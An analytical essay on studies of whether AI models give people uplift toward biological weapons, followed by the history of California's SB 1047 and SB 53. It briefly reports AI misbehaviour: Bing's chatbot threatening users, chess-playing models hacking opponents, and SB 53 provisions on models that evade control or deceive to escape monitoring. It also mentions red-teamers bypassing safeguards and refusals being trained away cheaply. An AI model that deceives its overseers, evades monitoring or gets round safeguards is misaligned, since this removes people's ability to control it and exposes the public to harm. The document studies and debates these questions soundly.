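The House members who wrote to NIST in December 2023 wanted evaluations that measured what they were supposed to measure. Researchers have since tried hard to produce such evaluations of the claim that AI could help people without expert training make biological weapons. In mid-2023 senators had little evidence beyond a company's summary of its own unpublished work, but by 2026 they could read the results of a randomised trial with 153 people in a real laboratory.

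### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate hearing in July 2023, where Bengio and Russell also testified, that some steps in making a biological weapon take knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that its scarcity helps keep everyone safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. They found that the models of the day could fill in some of the steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the models he expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing steps unless developers added safeguards.

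The forecast was clear enough, since it specified a capability, a date and a condition. The evidence was harder to judge. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei gave the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", offered senators a private briefing, and reported that all the officials already briefed had found the results disquieting. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* adds that the experts spent more than 150 hours on the work, which included learning to get round the model's safeguards. Experts can tell whether a model's answers are right, but the testimony described no group attempting the same steps without a model, so a senator could not learn from it how much the model had helped or what a beginner could have done with that help.

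The extrapolation rested on growth in computing. According to Amodei, the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Combined, these give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over the period of his forecast. No formula can predict from that growth whether a model will be able to explain why an experiment failed. Amodei's forecast that models would gain this ability was a judgement, supported by the progress he had watched since 2018.

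Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators of both parties were alarmed. Blumenthal, who had read the testimony beforehand, called the witnesses' views "objective, fact-based". He thought the most severe biological dangers were two years away, possibly less. He asked for much less evidence than House members did five months later, perhaps because governments already fear biological attacks and the harm needed no explanation. Amodei himself asked for better evidence, warning in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript that regulation would be "a rubber stamp" without a way to measure the risk.

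### RAND's planning exercise

The House members had criticized RAND's first report on the subject for its lack of peer review. In January 2024, RAND published a controlled comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers. Three teams worked on each of four imagined scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

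Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to debate their first scores before giving final ones. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so a plan with 9 for biology and 1 for security gets 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5. This is a sensible choice because an attack needs both parts to work.

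Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack.

Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last among all 15, although both had a model. Another extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. But its chat logs showed that its biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research. It also skipped the experts' discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

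Several teams complained that their model refused to answer, and one said it had ended up using Google instead. The study therefore fairly tested those models with their safeguards on, but it is a poor measure of the information they contained.

### What a small trial can miss

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Small studies tend to have low power.

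Suppose that 10% of novices can complete some task with the internet alone and 30% can do it with an AI model. A researcher recruits 20 people and gives ten of them the model. On average, one person will succeed without the model and three with it. With that result, a standard test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided) shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least as favourable to the model about 29% of the time, so the researcher would report no significant difference. To pass the usual 5% threshold, at least four people with the model must succeed if nobody without it does, and at least six if one person without it does. The chance of getting a result that passes, known as the trial's power, is only about 14%. The researcher would therefore fail to detect a tripling of the success rate roughly six times out of seven. To detect it 80% of the time, the researcher would need nearly 60 people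 in each group.

A result that isn't statistically significant can still rule out some effects. RAND's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in plan scores from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The study would almost certainly have detected a model that raised a plan's score from 3.5 to 7, but it might well have missed one that added half a point.

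Readers on both sides have missed this. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI risk, was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (large language models), though it did note the experiment's limitations. The news site DailyAI reported that the plans made with a model were "marginally less viable", which is true of these 12 plans, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. Walsh (2024), writing from the more worried side in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, fairly criticised RAND for overstating its conclusion, and correctly argued that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. But in RAND's case, the same difference would then have shown that models make attack planning worse.

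OpenAI ran a similar study in which people worked alone to find the information needed for one scenario, and reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". According to Walsh, critics objected to a statistical correction without which the result would have been significant. A researcher who makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one. Tightening the threshold for significance lowers that chance but also makes real effects easier to miss. A false reassurance about biological weapons could do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a decent argument for a looser threshold, provided the researcher chooses it before seeing the results.

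### Marginal risk and open models

Uplift is a comparison between people with AI and people without it. Marginal risk is the harm to expect from a technology beyond what people could do anyway. To estimate marginal risk from uplift, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how far they would get without help, whether the step that AI makes easier was the one stopping them, and how much harm a successful attack would do. The baseline risk is low. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. If AI doubled a tiny probability of attack, the (still tiny) risk of a pandemic may still be worth considerable effort to prevent.

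The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had to apply the idea to open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. In an executive order, Biden had asked the department whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, and NTIA received 332 public comments on the question.

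NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (July 2024) compared the risk of open models with that of existing technologies, including closed models. This is a demanding test, because if a closed model can already give an attacker the same help, an open one adds only the help that the closed model's safeguards would have blocked. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It left restrictions available as a later option and advised the government to monitor open models by supporting research, setting thresholds for action and measuring how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

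NTIA was less careful about biology. Its *Public Safety* chapter states flatly that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over sources on the internet. Two paragraphs earlier, the chapter cites RAND and calls the comparison between open models and other sources "unclear". RAND had tested two unnamed models from the year before, which can't support a claim about every model in mid-2024. RAND's result was especially weak evidence about open models, because the models it tested repeatedly refused its teams' requests. A person with the weights can train the refusals away, and NTIA itself cited an experiment in which researchers did so to one of Meta's models for less than $200.

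NTIA also admitted that the evidence to justify restrictions might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model. Nobody can recall published weights, so monitoring helps only if closed models reach a dangerous capability first and someone tests them before open models catch up. Waiting for evidence is therefore reasonable only if an official expects open models to lag by much more than a few months.

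### 153 novices in a laboratory

NTIA had also pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle, since somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Until 2026 hardly anyone had tested that part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, one with eight participants and one with ten. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

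A much larger study appeared in February 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, without being taught how to do them. The models ran without the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

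Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance: the number of people who completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The models looked more useful for cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing. In that task, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further in each task, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

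Participants with models and those without both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how someone else holds the equipment. Over the weeks, those with models found them less helpful, while those without grew more confident that a model would have helped them.

The main result has the same weakness as RAND's, despite the larger sample. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against a very large effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

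### 57 novices at a computer

The other February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave a very different impression. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and alternated between working with models and with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one coding task under one of the two conditions.

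The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. This was reported as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 17 is only about three and a half times 5, so that figure is probably a ratio of the odds of a right answer. Novices with models beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that both groups worked on, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

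The study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Participants necessarily knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop using one problem set early. Neither flaw looks big enough to explain a fourfold difference.

| Study | Participants | Work | With a model | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Written attack plan | 3.30 out of 9 | 3.52 out of 9 |
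| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct |

### How both can be true

A person can learn the right answer and still fail to carry it out. Suppose a project needs a correct design and then competent laboratory work, and that AI raises the share of novices who get the design right from 5% to 17%. If only 5% of those novices can do the laboratory work, with or without AI, overall success rises from 0.25% to 0.85%. Both increases are by a factor of 3.4, but the second amounts to only six more successes per thousand attempts. If none of them can do the laboratory work, overall success stays at zero. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital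 analysis than for physical work.

That explanation relies on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily write down. The explanation is probably incomplete. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chats from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A 2026 model recommended the right materials and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. A lack of tacit knowledge would hold novices back however good the models became, but developers are working to correct wrong advice. Only another trial with people can show how much the better advice helps.

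The laboratory trial also falls at the start of Amodei's two-to-three-year window. With safeguards off, mid-2025 models did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices. But Amodei had described a substantial risk, not a certainty, and the "many more actors" he mentioned need not be novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. None of the three studies in the table was designed to measure that.

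The computer study is more useful to a regulator deciding whether developers should filter answers or check who is asking, because it measures how far a model gives outsiders knowledge that only specialists used to have. The laboratory trial is more useful for judging how likely a beginner with a chatbot is to succeed, or for deciding whether to fund controls on materials and equipment. Quoting only one study can make AI look either harmless or extremely dangerous.

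### What has been enough for precaution

Companies and governments acted without waiting for significant results. Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued before RAND published its comparison, required developers to test whether their most advanced systems could help make biological or nuclear weapons, and to report what they found. A credible worry may be enough to justify requiring a test, because the requirement imposes little burden. NTIA wanted stronger evidence because it was considering restrictions that would have affected everyone who builds on open models.

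Anthropic acted on its own small trials. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* reported in March 2025 that the company's latest model gave novices some uplift, although the best plan anyone wrote with it still contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail. Later that year, participants using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, which contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies had only about eight to ten participants. A journal might not have accepted a trial that small, but it was reasonable evidence for a company deciding whether to add filters to its own product, because unnecessary filters would mostly have annoyed some biologists. Anthropic has noted that every safety framework published by a frontier AI company mentions biological risk.

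RAND's researchers came to disagree. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from examples of what models could do that they could already guide a motivated user. The models had improved since 2023, but the kind of evidence had also changed. Examples show what a model can provide, but not what the user would have managed without it, which RAND's first comparison was meant to measure. By August 2026, RAND was proposing nine ways to reduce a danger that Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised as potentially catastrophic yet manageable.

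The US government's position also shifted. Lutnick's 2025 list of "demonstrable risks" included biosecurity, although neither of the 2026 trials had appeared and RAND's was still the best-known controlled result. Biological weapons seem to have counted as demonstrable partly because they are real and familiar, regardless of what AI adds to them.

A different sort of evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) put the number of cases at five. Observed use answers the objection that nobody with the relevant skills would ask a chatbot, which no trial can do. But research that could support a weapon often has an innocent purpose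 too, and the cases can't show what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Gounder complained that no law had required Anthropic to act.

The conclusion can also depend on the choice of baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial testing whether the company's new model, Beam, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection used the trial to judge the marginal risk of releasing Beam, and stated that it was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. The comparison is fair for a single release, since an attacker who can already use one model gains little from another that is no better, but it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new model makes novices 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, a small trial would almost never detect the difference. After ten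 releases, novices would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed, though every developer could truthfully have reported a small marginal risk. A regulator can catch this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, as RAND did.

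## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make AI companies take precautions against catastrophe. It tried to define which models and harms the law would cover and how careful companies had to be. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the organisation that had published the one-sentence warning about extinction. The legislature passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

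### Turning the argument into law

The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. In June 2024 an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the time were trained with about a tenth as many operations, so the bill covered no existing model.

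The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger, but a developer can calculate it before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, its computing threshold could rise as computing got cheaper. At 10^18 operations per dollar, the bill's limit of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million, and a developer could use almost twice as many before the bill applied. The committee pointed out that the legislature might have to pass another law if models costing less than $100 million turned out to be dangerous.

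A "critical harm" was any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
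- other grave harms of comparable severity

The clause about crimes is the part of the bill closest to the loss-of-control argument. It doesn't mention goals, power or extinction, so a court could have applied it without deciding whether instrumental convergence is true.

Earlier drafts of the bill used the term "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable such a harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The committee found that this test of marginal risk had an odd result, since a robot that went on a stabbing spree might have fallen outside the bill because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The final bill instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

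### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

An early version of Wiener's bill, from March, let a developer avoid most of its duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) summarises this version. To make the determination, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, and certify this under penalty of perjury.

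A founder could easily read that as a demand to prove a negative about a model that did not exist yet, and to risk prosecution if they were wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer would have to train the model to learn whether it qualified for the exemption. The Chamber was right that hardly anyone could have used the exemption honestly, but it went too far in concluding that nobody could train a frontier model, because a developer without the exemption could still train one once it had safeguards in place.

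Legislators first softened the wording from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "provide reasonable assurance", as a marked-up draft on LegiPlex shows. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption, and under the final bill, developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi told worried readers that this is the default standard in common law and that "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". Californians already owe each other ordinary care in managing their property. A court would have considered, among other things, whether a developer's safety plan was worse than its competitors' plans. A company that took sensible precautions would not have breached its duty even if a disaster still occurred.

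The new wording was clearer, at least to lawyers, because courts have long applied the standard. It also set a weaker requirement, so it is hard to say which of the two changes reassured people.

### "Full shutdown"

The bill also required developers to be able to turn off a covered model. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described this as a "kill switch", and people who build on open models were alarmed. A start-up that has built a product on a downloaded model does not want another company to be able to turn that model off.

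Their fear had some basis in the text. Before the June amendments, the definition of a shutdown covered all copies of a model on computers held by its developer or by anyone who operated a computing cluster, and start-ups often rent such computers. The Chamber of Commerce called an exception for some licensed copies unnecessarily difficult to interpret. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to training, the original model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". The final version covered the original model only if a developer controlled it. Developers could build the shutdown into the hardware instead of the model. The Assembly committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

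Open developers had little to fear from SB 1047's treatment of kill switches, but no definition could remove their concern about modified copies. The bill made the original developer responsible for modified copies of its model unless somebody spent more than $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations on retraining one. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over such a wide range. It roughly estimated that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), 65 million times the 200,000 or so needed to start changing an OpenAI model's behaviour. Anyone with a model's weights could afford that much retraining. A developer that published its weights would therefore have had to argue that it had taken reasonable care even though strangers could undo the safeguards.

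### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Representative Zoe Lofgren criticized SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight months earlier, she had signed the letter to NIST about weak AI safety research, and her complaint about the bill was similar. She thought it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and relied on tests and guidance that did not exist. She supported its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, but urged the legislature to set the whole bill aside for further study.

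Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered four days later.

| Lofgren's objection | Wiener's reply |
|---|---|
| The bill largely ignores present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes | California considers bills one at a time, and others covered those harms |
| There is little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models | National security experts and the developers themselves take the risk seriously |
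| The standards and tests do not exist yet | NIST had published a draft, and companies had already promised to test |
| Kill switches would ruin businesses built on open models | Developers need only be able to shut down models in their possession |
| Companies may leave California | The duties apply to anyone who does business there |

Lofgren seems to have misread the bill on kill switches or relied on an old draft, and a clearer explanation could have settled that. Her complaint about tests was much stronger, because NIST's draft was a month old and nobody had a standard way to establish that a model could cause a critical harm. The final bill at least required developers only to consider outside guidance, whereas the March version had required many of them to implement all of it. Wiener also argued more broadly that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass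 a law.

He also wrote that existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation" and complained that opponents dismissed his supporters as "doomers". But others had made this connection before Lofgren. In June the Assembly committee had praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of AI "potentially resulting in human extinction", and its analysis reprinted the Center for AI Safety's statement. Supporters had used extinction to explain why the bill mattered and weapons to explain what it did, so opponents could attack whichever argument they found weaker.

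Lofgren and Wiener were both roughly right about the evidence. Wiener cited news reports, a biologist's prediction and company documents, including Amodei's testimony to the Senate. These showed that informed people were worried, but none compared people who had an AI model with people who did not. RAND's comparison that year had found no significant effect. Lofgren and Wiener disagreed about whether expert worry was enough to justify a law.

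### Who else wrote to Sacramento

On the day Lofgren wrote, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sent the state's leaders a letter supporting SB 1047. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" and said that AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks faced fewer rules than sandwich shops. They thought the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require testing, and saw a real possibility that some would arise within years. They cited no studies for these judgments and relied on their standing as experts.

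One of their arguments was that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because a company would have to pay for the audits, protocols and lawyers whether or not the danger was real. They made a better argument when they noted that large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same measures.

The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the industry group NetChoice, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It also quoted research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that research were correct, it would have little bearing on the risk of a person asking a model for help with a weapon.

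Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", argued that SB 1047 was well-intended but would harm American innovation. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), so she had a stake in how the state regulated AI. However, the bill would have covered World Labs only if it had spent nearly half that money on training a single model. Li objected to the bill's effects, so a better explanation of how AI might kill people would not have answered her objection.

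According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. OpenAI opposed it even though Sam Altman had asked the Senate the year before for an agency to license the most capable models. Wiener pointed out that his bill required no licence.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted more of Wiener's case than Lofgren had. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He gave several reasons for refusing to sign:

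- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so.
- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
- It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

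Newsom's point about smaller models supports a broader bill, while his point about basic functions supports a narrower one. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, made that complaint and called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

The remark about high-risk settings fits the harms Newsom knew from other bills. An algorithm that screens job applicants is dangerous because of where people use it, but a general model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous in any setting, even as a free chatbot that handles no sensitive data. Newsom may have missed this difference, or he may have thought the evidence for the pathogen risk was too weak to matter. He wrote that state rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science", which suggests he wanted different evidence.

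Newsom also had reason to protect California's AI industry. His veto message began by saying that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CBS News reported that earlier in September he had told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry". One of the bill's sponsors blamed the veto on the influence of wealthy technology companies. It isn't clear from the message alone how much concern for the industry affected his decision.

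### Should a law wait for demonstrated harm?

Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Li, supported her and Newsom's position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They wanted research on the marginal risk of each danger and a plan setting out which conditions would justify which policies. A government that acts without this knowledge may burden useful work without addressing the real danger.

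Bommasani and 19 colleagues returned to the subject in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 *Science* article cited by *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The colleagues included Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, the three people Newsom had asked to lead an expert group on AI rules. That group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with Bommasani as a lead writer, is less strict about evidence than the veto might suggest. The group accepted more than observed harms as evidence because the science of testing AI is less mature than medicine, where randomised trials can be required. It also recommended policies that would generate better evidence.

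In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to the 2024 article. They object to delaying transparency rules for lack of evidence, because those rules are how a government would get it. They also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory also get less study. A clean record proves little about rare disasters, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it exploded.

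They present three quotations and invite readers to guess which came from the AI debate. One is from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress. The three sound alike, but people can use the same words for good and bad reasons. The tobacco industry was disputing a large body of evidence about people who had already died, while Lofgren was asking for evidence that nobody had.

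Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including Li, had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and the article did not disclose those ties. A note added in October 2024 said some affiliations were missing but did not name them. The undisclosed ties are a fair reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

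The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led with nearly 100 experts, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if AI abilities jump suddenly.

The more a rule costs, the more evidence it needs. Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million and halves the chance that it causes $500 million of damage. The tests pay for themselves if that chance would be at least 0.8% without testing. Keeping the model off the market removes the whole risk, but at a cost of $100 million, it pays for itself only if the chance is at least 20%. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented harm, but it takes far less evidence to think that it exceeds 0.8% than to think that it exceeds 20%.

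The two groups of academics are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both would accept a light duty to disclose on modest evidence, and they disagree mainly about how much evidence a heavier duty should require. SB 1047 contained both kinds of duty. It would have required developers to keep test results and report incidents, which produces evidence, and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. When Newsom vetoed the whole bill for lack of evidence, he also gave up this source of evidence for the time being.

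### What changed in SB 53

Wiener built SB 53 on the expert group's report, and *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as adopting key elements of that report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
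|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Companies | Any developer of such a model | Any such developer, but most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm | "Critical harm": mass casualties (no number given) or $500 million of damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
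| Standard of care | Reasonable care | None, but a large developer must follow its own published framework |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
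| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if a violation does harm or threatens to; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the penalty for a model that cost $100 million in computing could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for the next. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

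SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 but more explicit about what AI safety researchers fear. Its opening findings mention "loss of control", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company, before any release, gets around oversight. A developer must also report a model that deceives it outside a test to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This applies even when nobody has been hurt.

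For other incidents, SB 53 requires less reporting than SB 1047 would have. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, SB 1047 would have required the developer to tell the attorney general within three days. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Near misses are a good source of evidence in fields where disasters are rare, but SB 53 may produce few reports of them.

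Under SB 53, a large developer decides for itself what counts as dangerous and what to do about it. The developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes materially false statements about it, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

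### Clearer language or weaker duties?

SB 53 is easier to understand than SB 1047. It sets a numerical threshold for mass casualties, and it requires companies to describe their tests rather than pass tests that nobody has agreed on, which answers one of Lofgren's main objections. But the history of the two bills suggests that SB 53's weaker duties helped it become law more than its clearer language did.

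Legislators had fixed the worst of SB 1047's wording by August 2024, but Newsom still vetoed it. He later signed SB 53, which kept features he had criticised. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and gives no special treatment to small, dangerous models or high-risk settings. SB 53 dropped the ban on unsafe releases and the liability provisions. Newsom's decision to sign it suggests that the threshold was not his main objection to SB 1047.

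The legislature also kept weakening SB 53 during debate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". These included dropping the independent audits planned from 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some changes made definitions more precise, but most reduced what a company has to do. The AI safety newsletter *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill a "weaker sequel". Two industry groups still opposed it in September 2025, and others wanted further amendments.

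Two other things changed between the bills. Newsom now had a report from experts he had chosen, one of whom had opposed SB 1047, and it would have been awkward to call a bill based on their work unscientific. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have signaled to Wiener that he could try again. There was also more evidence, and the committee could cite experiments from the past year, including one in which AI models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent. No bill combined SB 1047's duties with SB 53's language and the experts' backing, so the effect of each change remains uncertain.

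New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which is evidence against the view that only weak duties can pass. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits begin in 2028, two years before the audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would have begun.

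## The blackmail experiment: a staged test as evidence

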